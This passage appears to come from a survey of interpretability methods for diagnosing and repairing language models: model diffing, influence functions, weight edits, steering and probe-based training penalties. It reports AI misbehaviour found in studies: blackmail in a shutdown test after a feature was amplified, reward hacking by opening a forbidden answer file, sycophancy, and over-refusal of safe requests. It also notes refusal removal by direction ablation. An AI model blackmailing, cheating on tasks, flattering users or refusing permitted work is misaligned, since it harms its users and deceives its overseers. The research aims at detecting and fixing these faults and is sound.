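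Crosscoders can miss real differences too, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations lowers the loss more than a feature that helps with only one model's. Jiralerspong and Bricken dealt with this by reserving some features for each model. When they compared Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, they found a feature in Qwen for agreeing with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Steering with the Qwen feature turned censorship of sensitive topics on or off.

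Reserving a feature for one model stops the crosscoder from using it for the other, but the other model may still contain the concept. The researchers therefore trained a separate linear map to translate directions between the models and checked whether the translated directions had the same effect. The reserved features were harder to translate than those a standard crosscoder had marked as exclusive. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) finds that existing crosscoder training methods are too insensitive to recover the subtle shifts that narrow fine-tuning can cause.

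A cheaper alternative is to have a language model read both versions' replies and list the differences. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared this with a method that passes the replies through a third model and counts which of its features are active. Neither method examines the internals of the two models being compared. Both detected that a model trained on risky financial advice had begun to give harmful advice, but only the language model method detected that the trained model's replies had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68. Both failed on a model trained to assume that its user was a woman, because the assumption rarely appeared in its replies. The researchers think access to the internals might plausibly have revealed it.

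### Estimating the influence of a training example

An influence function estimates how much the loss on a chosen test output would change if one training example counted for slightly more. The formula is

influence = −*g*_test × *H*⁻¹ × *g*_train

where *g*_test is the gradient of the loss on the test output and *g*_train is the gradient of the loss on the training example. *H* is the curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient of the total training loss changes as the weights move.

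Suppose a model has a single weight, with a test gradient of 3, a training gradient of −1 and a curvature of 2:

−3 × ½ × (−1) = +1.5

The training gradient of −1 means that the example's loss falls as the weight increases, so giving the example more importance pushes the weight up. The loss on the other examples limits this increase, and with a curvature of 2 the weight rises by half a unit for each unit of added importance. The test loss rises by 3 for each unit of weight, so it rises by 1.5 for each unit of added importance. With a curvature of 20, the other examples would limit the increase more, and the influence would be 0.15.

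The estimate applies to small changes in an example's importance. If the training loss is an average over 1,000 examples, removing this example lowers its importance by 0.001, and the test loss falls by about 0.0015. When the test output is an unwanted reply, engineers look for examples with negative influence, which lower the loss on that reply and so make it more likely.

In a real model, the gradients are long lists and the curvature is a table with a row and a column for every weight. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) gives the size of this table for one layer as the square of the number of weights in the layer. A layer that turns 4,096 numbers into another 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights, so its table would have about 281 trillion entries and be far too large to invert.

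The usual remedy is an approximation called EK-FAC, which assumes that a layer's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs. EK-FAC can then build the table from two much smaller ones, each with about 16.8 million entries in this example. A further step corrects the estimated curvature along each direction. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) applies EK-FAC to each layer separately, which leaves out interactions between layers.

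The formula also assumes a loss with a single lowest point. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) notes that a neural network's loss isn't like this, so the score is closer to the effect of adjusting the finished model towards the example while keeping it near its current state, and doesn't estimate the result of full retraining. The paper divides each score by a measure of the size of the example's gradient so that a few examples with very large gradients don't dominate the ranking.

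Even with a good approximation, the program has to compute a gradient for every training example it considers. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) lists this among the main obstacles to using the method on large models. The newer library *dattri-LLM* (2026) is on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest earlier libraries. According to *Better Hessians Matter* (2025), researchers have used influence functions on language models with 50 billion weights.

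The rankings can still be unreliable. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), EK-FAC performed poorly on a model with 2.8 billion weights, and repeating the calculation with the same settings sometimes gave different results. That check used only 400 training examples, which may have included few relevant ones. In small models, high-scoring examples also tend to share words with the output, so a simple text search could find them.

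Influence functions have been most useful where engineers could act on the ranking of training examples and measure the result. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2017 study that used them to find mislabelled examples and improve a model's accuracy. They also cite a 2025 robotics project that removed harmful demonstrations and achieved the best results to date with a third of the original data. Retraining without the suspected examples is the most direct check on an attribution, but it is rarely affordable for pre-training data.

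### Matching words and matching features

Exact text matching doesn't use gradients. Barez and colleagues give the example of OLMoTrace, which finds the longest stretches of a model's output that also occur word for word in its training data. Anyone can check a match, whereas an influence score is an estimate. But a match doesn't prove that the model learned the passage from that document, especially if the same words occur in thousands of others. Matching also misses paraphrases and examples that taught the model a general habit.

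Some methods published in 2026 use internal features or activations to connect behaviour with data. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text related to the features that caused emergent misalignment. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents, which fits OpenAI's idea that the misaligned characters come from pre-training. But a million documents are a small sample of a pre-training corpus, and finding text related to a feature doesn't show that training on it created the feature.

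*Mechanistic Data Attribution* applies influence functions to particular parts of a network, such as the induction heads described earlier, to find the training examples that shaped them. *STRIDE* (2026) measures how training on different subsets of the data shifts a model's activations. It assumes that any one output depends on only a few examples, so it can infer each example's contribution from the combined effects of overlapping subsets. Laboratories use similar reasoning to find a few infected people by testing pooled blood samples. In one case, attribution traced the structure of a model's answer to proofs about √3 and ∛3 in the training data.

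### Three odd outputs from 801-30B

The team behind 801-30B, whose work on unbalanced experts appeared earlier, also had to find faults in the model's training data. The data consisted of 1,053 subsets produced by six processing pipelines with more than 30 stages. During the two pilot runs, AI agents read the model's replies to greetings and common questions and looked for recurring oddities. *No Second Run* describes three of these oddities.

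| What the model did | Fault in the data | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Given only the word "deepseek", it wrote what looked like a secret access key, then repeated a block of settings until it reached the length limit | Poorly cleaned configuration files among the code | Removed such files' uncleaned content |
| Asked to recommend a dinner, it set itself a multiple-choice question about whether a sentence made sense | Many questions of this form in a public question-and-answer collection | Filtered synthetic data more strictly |
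| Given a heading for a new example, it wrote an endless series of nearly identical division problems | Synthetic data generated from prompts with too little variety | Rewrote the prompts to produce more varied examples |

The agents wrote a detector for each pattern and ran the detectors over all 1,053 subsets. People decided which of the matching subsets to investigate first. The agents then traced those subsets back through the pipelines, inspecting the data at each stage until they found where the fault entered. The agents proposed repairs, people approved or rejected them, and the team tested the model again. *No Second Run* doesn't give the rate of each odd output before and after its repair, so it is unclear how well the repairs worked.

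The team didn't need activations or influence scores for this search, because each fault had left a recognisable pattern in both the output and the data. Text search is quick enough to try first on any fault of this kind. It would have been little help with the model that suggested robbing a bank, because that model's training examples were about car maintenance. A detector for cats would also have found nothing in the number sequences that taught another model to love cats, although cats showed up in that model's activation differences.

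## Repairing a model by changing its weights or activations

The 801-30B team could clean its data and train again because the faults had appeared in pilot runs. Developers who find a fault in a finished model have five main choices: retrain it on better data, fine-tune it, edit chosen weights directly, steer its activations while it runs, or leave it alone and filter its outputs.

Retraining removes the fault at its source if the engineers have found the right data, but it takes far more computation than the other repairs and can introduce new faults. Fine-tuning takes much less, as in OpenAI's experiment, which used a few hundred or fewer examples of secure code. Fine-tuning needs examples of the right behaviour, and it usually changes weights throughout the network, so engineers have to check for unintended changes in other behaviour.

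A filter checks each reply before the user sees it. It can't damage the model, and engineers can update it without touching the weights. But it adds a step to every reply and blocks some good ones by mistake. When it blocks a reply, the user gets no answer unless the model tries again. A filter suits faults that are easy to recognise in text, such as a leaked access key.

Editing and steering make direct use of what engineers have learned about a model's internals. An edit adds no computation when the model runs, and engineers can undo it by restoring the old weights. Steering is even easier to turn off, and engineers can vary its strength from one request to the next, but everyone who runs the model has to keep applying it. Both methods can work with very few examples, but the engineer has to choose the right place and direction for the change.

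### A rank-one edit with two numbers

Suppose a layer receives two numbers and multiplies them by a table of weights with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each row's dot product with the input gives one output number. This table is the identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged.

An engineer wants the input (1, 0) to produce (0, 1), but it currently produces (1, 0). The output has to change by (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), so the engineer adds −1 to the top entry of the table's first column and 1 to the bottom entry, leaving the second column unchanged. The rows are now (0, 0) and (1, 1).

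| Input | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |

The edit worked and left (0, 1) unaffected, but it changed the output for (1, 1), an input the engineer never considered. The layer now also gives the same output for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so later layers can't distinguish them.

For a table *W*, an input *k* and a desired output *v*, the general form of the edit is

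*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*u*ᵀ

where *u* is any list whose dot product with *k* is 1. The output for another input *x* moves by (*u* · *x*) × (*v* − *Wk*). Mathematicians call this a rank-one change because it moves every output along the same line, though by different amounts. In the example, *u* is (1, 0), and its dot product with (1, 1) is 1, so that input receives the whole change.

The engineer could protect (1, 1) by choosing *u* = (1, −1), whose dot product with (1, 1) is 0. But its dot product with (0, 1) is −1, so that input now produces (1, 0). No choice of *u* protects both inputs, because (1, 0) equals (1, 1) − (0, 1), and any table of weights that gives the old outputs for (1, 1) and (0, 1) must also give the old output for (1, 0). A real layer has thousands of positions, so it has more room to avoid such conflicts, but it also has far more inputs to protect.

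### Editing facts with ROME and MEMIT

In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues used rank-one edits to change single facts in GPT models. Their method, ROME, built on the idea that the transformer blocks that process each token separately work like a memory. The first half of a block detects a pattern, and the second half supplies the matching content. Orgad and colleagues trace this idea to a 2021 study that did not propose a specific repair, and they cite the later editing methods as some of the best-tested practical results of interpretability.

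ROME's designers first looked for the place where a model retrieves a fact. They ran the model on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", then ran it again with random noise added to the tokens for "Eiffel Tower", so that it no longer gave the right answer. They then copied activations from the first run into the second, one place at a time. They called this form of activation patching causal tracing. Restoring the activations of the middle-layer blocks at the last token of the name had a strong effect on the answer.

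To make the model place the tower in Rome, they took the activation inside one of these blocks as *k*. They used gradients to find an output *v* that made the model say "Rome", then made the rank-one change. They calculated *u* from the layer's usual inputs so that the edit would have little effect on common inputs. Their next method, MEMIT, also from 2022, spread the changes over several layers and could insert thousands of facts at once.

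A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested such consequences in 2023 and found that edited models often got them wrong. Putting the new fact in the prompt gave better results than the weight edits they tested.

Repeated edits caused worse damage. When Akshat Gupta and colleagues applied ROME and MEMIT edits one after another in 2024, the models gradually forgot earlier edits and became worse at unrelated tasks, then abruptly lost much of their ability. Sometimes a single ROME edit ruined a model. The group later traced these sudden failures to an inconsistency in ROME's code, and a corrected version avoided them. A newer method, AlphaEdit, restricts each edit to directions that have almost no effect on a large sample of inputs the engineer wants to preserve. In the formula above, this means choosing *u* so that its dot product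 with each of those inputs is close to zero.

Fine-tuning can fail on long series of edits too. In *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, Kim made 10,000 edits in sequence. After full fine-tuning or LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small addition to the weights, the model recalled at most 36.3 per cent of the new facts, and its perplexity rose above 1,000, which made its predictions almost useless. With a separate layer that stores new facts outside the network, the model answered 99.9 per cent of the edited questions and kept 98.2 per cent of its unrelated answers unchanged. Kim designed that layer and tested it on a small model, so the comparison needs repeating elsewhere, but it is a reason to keep facts that change often out of the weights.

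### Where a fact is and where to edit it

ROME seems to work like ordinary debugging, finding where a model retrieves a fact and making the change there. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether locating a fact this way helps in choosing which layer to edit. Across many facts, they found almost no relationship between how strongly causal tracing pointed to a layer and how well an edit at that layer worked. Some layers were better to edit than others, regardless of what tracing had shown about the particular fact.

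They also tried other goals, such as erasing a fact. Tracing helped slightly with only one, making the model recover a fact from a noisy prompt, which is nearly the same task as tracing itself.

The likely explanation is that each layer adds to a running total that passes to the next layer. An edit at one layer can add enough new information to the total to outweigh what another layer contributes. It can therefore change the answer without touching the part of the network that supplied the old one, just as a programmer can overwrite a variable without finding the line that set it wrongly.

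Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch reached a similar conclusion in 2025 with edits intended to make a model more truthful. When they used the best possible edit at each location, editing randomly chosen attention heads worked about as well as editing the heads that earlier research had singled out. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the engineer has found the mechanism behind the behaviour.

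Phillip Guo and colleagues reported a more favourable result for localisation in 2024. They changed only the parts of a model that look up a fact, which they found by studying the mechanism in more detail. These changes held up better than others when the researchers asked for the fact in a different format or tried to train it back into the model. Knowing where the model looks up a fact may therefore help an edit last, even though it isn't necessary for changing the answer. Engineers will see this difference only if they test an edit with more than the prompt they used to make it.

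### When steering works

Ordinary steering adds the same amount of a direction to every activation, but the effect varies by input. Choosing a direction that disturbs fewer other features can reduce side effects, but Lee and colleagues don't think this solves the problem of features that play different roles in different contexts.

Joschka Braun and colleagues partly explained this in 2025 when they found that steering was more effective if the activation differences used to compute the steering direction pointed in similar directions. Suppose an engineer has two pairs of texts, and each pair has one text with the unwanted property and one without. If the activations in the pairs differ by (2, 0.1) and (2, −0.1), the average difference is (2, 0), which is close to both. Differences of (5, 3) and (−1, −3) have the same average, but neither is close to it. An engineer can check how well the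 differences align before steering the model.

The difficulty in steering a model with sparse autoencoders is picking the right feature. Dana Arad and colleagues found in 2025 that the features that respond to a topic in the input often differ from those that affect what the model writes about it. Selecting features for their effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective.

In its May 2026 note, Anthropic tried to make this selection using a feature's connections to later features. The earlier example of the two features for green came from this work. In another example, researchers asked a model for the colour of a sapphire, and three active features seemed to be about blue. Their connections suggested that one was about colours in general, another about the red, green and blue values that computers use, and the third about naming the colour blue. Suppressing the third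 changed the answer to red, but suppressing either of the others did not.

The connections also account for most of the improvement in the ranking test described earlier. Adding only the connections lowered the language model's score to 0.381, while adding only the words that each feature promotes lowered it to 0.446, barely better than before.

Anthropic applied the same method to a test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognised the test and refused to take part. Among several features related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of discussing it. Amplifying this feature made the model blackmail the person, while amplifying the others had no effect. This makes it the obvious feature to monitor or suppress, although the experiment doesn't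 show that it would cause blackmail without being amplified.

Engineers can also steer a model by changing its weights instead of its activations. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes fine-tuning one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another towards its opposite, then subtracting one set of weight changes from the other. Engineers can add the difference to the model's weights, or subtract it, to adjust traits such as sycophancy. This often carried over to new situations better than activation steering did, but it requires two rounds of fine-tuning.

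Prompting and fine-tuning often beat steering in AxBench, a benchmark that Orgad and colleagues cite. One exception is Sieve, a 2024 study in which Adam Karvonen and colleagues tried to make a language model write tests for Python code without using regular expressions, which are compact patterns for matching text. As a baseline, they told the model in the prompt not to use regular expressions, but it often did anyway. They then found sparse autoencoder features for regular expressions and suppressed them when they became active. This controlled the behaviour better than the simpler methods they tried, and the model could still write useful tests. Lee and colleagues also count Sieve as a success, though they describe it as promoting these features to help with code that needed regular expressions.

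Sieve had two advantages that many repairs lack. The unwanted behaviour closely matched a feature, and the steering switched on only when that feature was active, which left most of the model's work unaffected. Regular expressions are easy to detect in code, though, so a developer could instead have rejected the tests that used them and asked for new ones, which would have meant running the model again. Steering would have a clearer advantage over this approach if no simple program could recognise the fault.

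### How GPT-6 Astra edited a small Qwen model

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and two colleagues at MIT asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make another model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics by changing its weights without training it (*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, 2026). Qwen3.5-0.8B is a small open model with about 800 million weights. In its optional thinking mode, it writes out long reasoning before answering, but it often repeated itself until it ran out of space.

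After Astra changed 0.016 per cent of the weights, the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. The share of answers that reached the 32,768-token limit fell from 93.0 to 33.1 per cent, according to *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026). The model's score on an instruction-following test also rose from 21.0 to 62.3 per cent.

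Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, reconstructed how Astra made the edit:

1. It read some of Qwen's answers and confirmed that looping was a serious problem. The prompt had already mentioned looping as a possible issue.
2. It wrote short pairs of texts, with and without repetition, and used them to compute a direction for looping.
3. It looked for places in the network where changing this direction would help, and settled on layers 15 and 19.
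4. It subtracted multiples of the direction from some of the output weights in those layers.

The edit changes the output weights of 64 neurons in each of two layers. Each neuron has 1,024 output weights, for a total of 131,072. In each layer, this is a rank-one change like the one in the two-number example. If *d* is the looping direction, *a* is the list of neuron activations and *c* is the list of multiples, the edit changes the layer's output by −(*c* · *a*)*d*. Suppose *c* is (0.1, 0.2) for two of the neurons. The edit subtracts 0.6*d* when their activations are (4, 1) and 0.05*d* when they are (0.5, 0).

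Wang and colleagues describe the edit as activation steering with a strength that depends on the input. They improved the edit by training the list that sets the strength. They also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a much better steering direction than Qwen's real answers did.

For the edit to be selective, the chosen neurons should be more active when the model is looping. TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground*, an online demonstration, found that the edit acted about two to four times as strongly inside loops as in the rest of the same answer. However, it examined only four loops and presents the result as a correlation.

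### A simpler repair for the same fault

The model's documentation includes a warning about thinking loops, and thinking is off by default. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) collects several attempts to repeat the experiment. In one of them, Jonathan Coletti tested both versions of the model on MATH-500, with thinking on and off.

| | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
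| Original weights | 7.4% | 45.8% |
| Edited weights | 50.2% | 43.6% |

Switching thinking off achieved most of the improvement without changing the weights. The edited model with thinking on scored 4.4 points higher than the original with thinking off, so the edit may still be useful to people who want the thinking mode. Takehi and colleagues similarly defend the edit by arguing that changing the setting doesn't fix the weights. But the edit is only useful as a repair if it does better than changing the setting, so 4.4 points is a fairer measure of its benefit than 40.

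With thinking off, loops were rare, and the edit meant to stop them made the model slightly worse. Its score on MATH-500 fell by 2.2 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.1 to 4.3), and its scores on tests of school arithmetic and instruction following fell by 1.4 and 1.7 points.

Takehi and colleagues acknowledge that the edit didn't teach the model any mathematics. They also asked Astra to improve Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops. Its score rose from 6.8 to at most 7.7 per cent.

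### Understanding or search

To edit Qwen, Astra formed a correct idea of the fault and found a direction associated with it, then used trial and error to decide which weights to change and by how much. Barry (2026) estimates in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* that the trial and error took about eight hours and 28 of the 50 test runs on Qwen that the researchers allowed. A linear program, a standard method for finding the best set of numbers within fixed limits, could do the same job in a couple of steps of about a minute each.

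Barry's version changed only an eighth as many weights. According to Novaknown, it scored 51.7 per cent, compared with 50.9 for Astra's edit in the same test. Barry's version reused Astra's layers and direction, and its score was 47.8 per cent when he supplied a different direction. Astra's diagnosis of which layers and direction to use therefore mattered most, and once that was known, a routine calculation could replace the rest of the search.

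The diagnosis followed a known method. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) compares it to how people already remove refusals from open models, by finding a direction from contrasting texts and reducing the weights that produce it. *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (Honnibal, 2026) adds that Astra wrote Python programs to work on Qwen, but read raw weights without tools in some of the other experiments.

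Astra also did poorly when it had fewer chances to test its ideas. With 10 test runs the edited model scored 12.3 per cent on MATH-500, and with 25 it scored 14.1 per cent. But Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, points out that the researchers made only one attempt at each budget, so luck may explain part of the difference. The successful attempt took 20.3 hours, including a service outage of nearly five hours. Nobody has shown why Qwen starts to loop, and the edit didn't require knowing the cause.

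A smaller experiment by the same researchers is better evidence of a repair based on reading weights. They gave Astra a network that controlled a simulated car, which had to back up before it could jump over an obstacle. The network failed in all 256 attempts. Astra changed 3.5 per cent of the network's weights without running any code, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 tests. Maier considers this a solid measurement, though of only one edit to one network.

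The same approach failed on sycophancy, which is closer to the faults that concern developers of language models. When Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to identify a sycophantic model from its weights alone, it was wrong in all four attempts. When they also gave Astra attention patterns on texts it had chosen, it was right in all three attempts, a result that guessing would produce one time in eight.

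## Using internal representations as a training signal

Engineers can also use a model's internals during training to make it less likely to learn a fault, whereas edits and steering repair a model after it has learned one. *Intentional design*, a 2026 essay from Goodfire, which makes the research agent Silico, describes the aim as using interpretability tools to shape what a model learns from each example.

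Engineers want to use internal representations as a training signal because a task score doesn't specify how a model should do the task, as the earlier example of translating "doctor" into Spanish showed. Better data sometimes rules out the wrong method, but engineers may not have such data or may not know what to look for. Internal representations give them another way to specify the method they want.

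### Expressing a concept and relying on it

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, add one term to the usual training objective:

total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

The penalty uses the model's internals to measure how far the model breaks a rule, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training.

A rule can limit how much of a concept appears in the model's output or activations (expression), or how much the output depends on the concept (reliance). For example, a model that screens résumés may encode the applicant's gender, but its score should not depend on gender. When refusing a harmful request, by contrast, a model has to rely on recognising the harm without expressing any in its reply.

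Another program can often judge whether a model expresses a concept by reading the output, but whether the model relies on that concept depends on how it calculates the output. For example, a program can detect that a résumé mentions gender, but it can't tell from the text whether the model's score would change if the gender did. Fel and colleagues therefore measure how much the score changes when the activation moves along the concept's direction, and square the result.

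Suppose a screening model's activation has one entry for qualifications and one for gender. In the training data, every qualified applicant is a man and every unqualified applicant is a woman, so the activation is always (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The model computes a weighted sum of the two entries, and the training penalty is the square of the weight on gender.

| Weights | Qualified man (1, 1) | Unqualified woman (−1, −1) | Qualified woman (1, −1) | Penalty |
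|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | −2 | −2 | 4 |

All three models give the same scores on the training data and so have the same task loss, but they treat a qualified woman very differently. If λ is 0.1, the penalty adds 0, 0.1 and 0.4 to the total loss, so training favours the model that ignores gender. The activation still contains the gender entry, which a probe could read.

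### A score as a reward, or gradients through the probe

Rules about expression suit reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own attempts. A probe scores each attempt for the unwanted concept, and the training program subtracts λ times that score from the reward. If an attempt earns a reward of 1, the probe's score is 0.5 and λ is 0.4, the new reward is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The program treats the probe's score as a fixed number, as it would a grade from a person.

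The program can also send gradients through the probe and adjust the model's weights to lower the probe's score for the same attempt, even if the words stay the same. This gives a more detailed signal than a reward does, but it directly changes the activations that the probe reads.

In either case, the model's activations drift as its weights change. To keep the scoring consistent, engineers can run the probe on a frozen copy of the model. The copy processes the text that the model in training generates, and its activations for a given text never change.

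### Birds, backgrounds and chest drains

Fel and colleagues first tested reliance rules on a deliberately misleading set of bird photographs. In all 2,066 training images, land birds appeared on land and water birds on water, so a model could fit the labels using either the bird or the background. The test set had 256 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds. They calculated a direction for the background from 64 birds, also shown on both backgrounds, without using labels for the type of bird.

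The accuracies reported here are for the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. With ordinary training, DINOv2, an image network, scored 51.6 per cent, little better than guessing. A reliance penalty on the last layer raised this to between 93 and 97.7 per cent, depending on how reliance was measured. Penalties on a middle layer gave 85.9 to 93.8 per cent.

The main comparison methods erase the background from the activations instead of discouraging the model from using it. When most of the network was frozen, erasure worked about as well as the penalties, but it reduced the original background probe's accuracy to near chance, while the penalties left the probe working. The penalties also gave better accuracy than erasure when the whole network was trainable and the researchers intervened at the middle layer.

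The choice of direction mattered more than the choice of penalty in the frozen network. Accuracy on the worst group was about 90 per cent with the difference between the average activations, and about 80 per cent with the direction from a trained probe. A probe is trained to separate two groups as cleanly as possible, so it may find a direction along which the activations barely move, but a penalty has to act on the direction in which they move when the background changes.

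Engineers can also make a rule conditional. In one test, a classifier had to recognise golf balls by the tee if the picture contained one and by the ball otherwise. In pictures with a tee, covering the tee lowered the classifier's score by about 27 per cent, and covering the ball by about 7 per cent.

The medical test concerned pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, which shows up on X-rays, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. Fel and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,152 X-rays, half with both a collapsed lung and a drain and half with neither. Its accuracy on the group of X-rays it classified worst was 33.3 per cent, compared with 56.0 per cent for the same classifier trained on balanced data. Adding a training penalty based on labelled drains closed most of the gap.

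The researchers then had Claude Opus 5.5 look for the shortcut. They took the 120 sparse autoencoder features that best separated the two classes and showed Claude the five X-rays on which each feature was strongest. One version of the prompt didn't mention drains and asked only for cues that were not themselves evidence of the disease. Claude picked out 38 features, including ones for drains, heart-monitor leads, printed text and image borders. Some of the penalties built from these features matched or beat training on balanced data.

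This is a promising way to find shortcuts that nobody has listed, but the test was small. Each group had only 25 test patients, so one patient changes its score by four points. The researchers also calculated the directions from 600 X-rays they had already balanced using drain labels, so the procedure depended on somebody knowing about drains.

### Persona vectors and sycophancy

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced Anthropic's persona vectors in 2025. These are directions for character traits such as sycophancy. An engineer describes a trait in ordinary language. An automated procedure then generates replies with and without the trait and computes the direction from their average activations, as in ordinary steering. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents persona vectors as a way to monitor traits and to suppress them without retraining by subtracting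 the vector.

Chen and colleagues also used the vectors during training, but added the vector for the unwanted trait instead of subtracting it. Suppose fine-tuning would move a model's activation along the sycophancy direction from 1 to 3. If the researchers add 2 throughout training, the model can fit the data with little change to its weights. When they stop adding the vector after training, the activation falls back to about 1. They found that this method limited the trait with less harm to general ability than subtracting the vector afterwards.

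Engineers can also use the vector to flag data before training on it. They measure how strongly the replies in a dataset point along the vector and compare this with the model's own replies to the same prompts. A large difference predicts that training will strengthen the trait. Chen and colleagues used this method to find problem examples that a language model acting as a judge had missed.

Flagging works only if the trait is visible in individual examples. Fel and colleagues studied a case where it mostly isn't. The open language model OLMo 3 becomes more sycophantic during preference training, which teaches it to favour one reply in each pair over the other. Most preferred replies came from Qwen3-32B and most rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. A judge found sycophancy in less than 1 per cent of the data, and more often in the rejected replies. The suspected cause is that the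 larger Qwen model is more than ten times as sycophantic as the smaller one, and OLMo learns from the overall difference between them.

The researchers measured sycophancy by asking the model factual multiple-choice questions, telling it that its answers were wrong, and counting how often it changed them. They calculated a direction from replies in which the model changed its answer and replies in which it kept it. Steering with this direction could move the rate anywhere from 90 per cent to zero, which shows that the direction affects the behaviour. During preference training, they then penalised the model for relying on this direction to favour one reply over another.

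The best version of the penalty kept sycophancy close to its level before preference training, and the model still made the usual gains on six benchmarks. It worked on models with 7, 13 and 32 billion weights. The alternatives did less well:

- Removing 30,000 pairs that activated a sycophancy probe reduced the behaviour only slightly.
- Lowering the reward for individual sycophantic replies, or prompting for the trait during training so that the model would not adopt it by default, worked no better than lowering the learning rate. Sycophancy fell, but the model also learned less.
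- Steering with the sycophancy direction during training, as Chen and colleagues had done, gave moderate results.

Some penalties that had worked on the bird photographs failed here, so an engineer with a new problem would have to try several. The test also covers only one form of sycophancy, giving in when challenged, and the direction came from conversations of the same kind. It doesn't show whether the model would also stop praising a user's bad poem.

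### Reward hacking with a forbidden file

Reward hacking means getting a high score by a method the developers didn't intend. Fel and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B a puzzle that required combining numbers to reach a target. In the prompt, they gave a range containing the target and instructed the model not to open a separate file that contained the exact answer. The reward depended only on solving the puzzle in as few attempts as possible.

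With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model went from opening the file in about 15 per cent of attempts to opening it in 100 per cent within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. The researchers then subtracted an internal score for cheating from the reward. They tried using the score only as a reward, sending gradients through it, and calculating it with a separate frozen model. All three nearly eliminated the cheating within about ten updates, and honest solutions rose to 96 to 98 per cent.

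Subtracting a score for a random direction had no such effect, so the improvement depended on what the score measured. Discarding every attempt that opened the file worked in only one of three runs.

The effect carried over to chess puzzles that the model hadn't trained on, which also came with a forbidden answer file. Before this training, the model opened the file in 30 per cent of puzzles and solved 26 per cent honestly. After ordinary training on the number puzzle, it opened the file in 99 per cent and solved 1 per cent honestly. The models trained with an internal score opened the file in at most 0.4 per cent of puzzles. They solved 48 to 60 per cent honestly when the score came from their own activations, and 71 per cent when it came from the frozen model.

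However, the number puzzle was easy to solve without cheating. The target was always the lowest number in the range, so a model that learned this could earn the full reward. The penalty might not work as well on a task where cheating is much easier than any permitted method.

A further experiment used the internal score as the entire reward to train two language models to give fewer harmful answers. When the score was calculated on a frozen copy of the model, harmfulness on a standard test fell from about 0.7 to 0.01, compared with 0.16 and 0.19 for an earlier method that sends gradients through a probe. But the models also refused 14 to 20 per cent of safe requests, compared with 2 to 10 per cent under the earlier method. When training continued for hundreds of updates, their answers to harmful requests turned into long moralising passages or strings of refusals, which received low harmfulness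 scores but were useless as writing.

### Rewards against hallucination

Internal scores can also replace an expensive grader. Checking whether a long answer contains made-up facts normally takes a person or a capable model with web search. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, also from Goodfire, trained probes on labels from such a grader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used them to train the smaller Gemma 3 12B:

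1. As Gemma writes, probes mark each factual claim and estimate the probability that it is false.
2. If a claim looks doubtful, the program asks Gemma whether to keep, retract or correct it.
3. Other probes, running on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, score the retraction or correction.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward also depends on whether the response is readable and on topic.

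The full system reduced hallucinations by 58 per cent. Of this, 10 points came from Gemma making fewer false claims, and 13 from it retracting or correcting false claims. The other 35 came from inserting these retractions and corrections into the answer as Gemma wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Most of the benefit therefore requires running the probes whenever the model is in use, since the trained model on its own hallucinated only 10 per cent less.

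Calculating rewards with the probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000. The researchers also generated 256 possible responses to each false claim and compared two ways of selecting the best one. The response selected using the probes was right nearly 15 percentage points more often than the one selected using Gemma's written ratings. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about accuracy that was missing from its written ratings.

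Gemma did not achieve this by saying less, since it made an average of 63.4 factual claims per answer after training and 63.6 before. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and its scores on nine other benchmarks changed by about a point or less. The system still missed 44 per cent of false claims and mishandled 42 per cent of those it caught. Gemini also graded the final results, so any mistakes it makes consistently could affect both the training and the evaluation, although the researchers checked samples by hand.

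### The dispute over training against detectors

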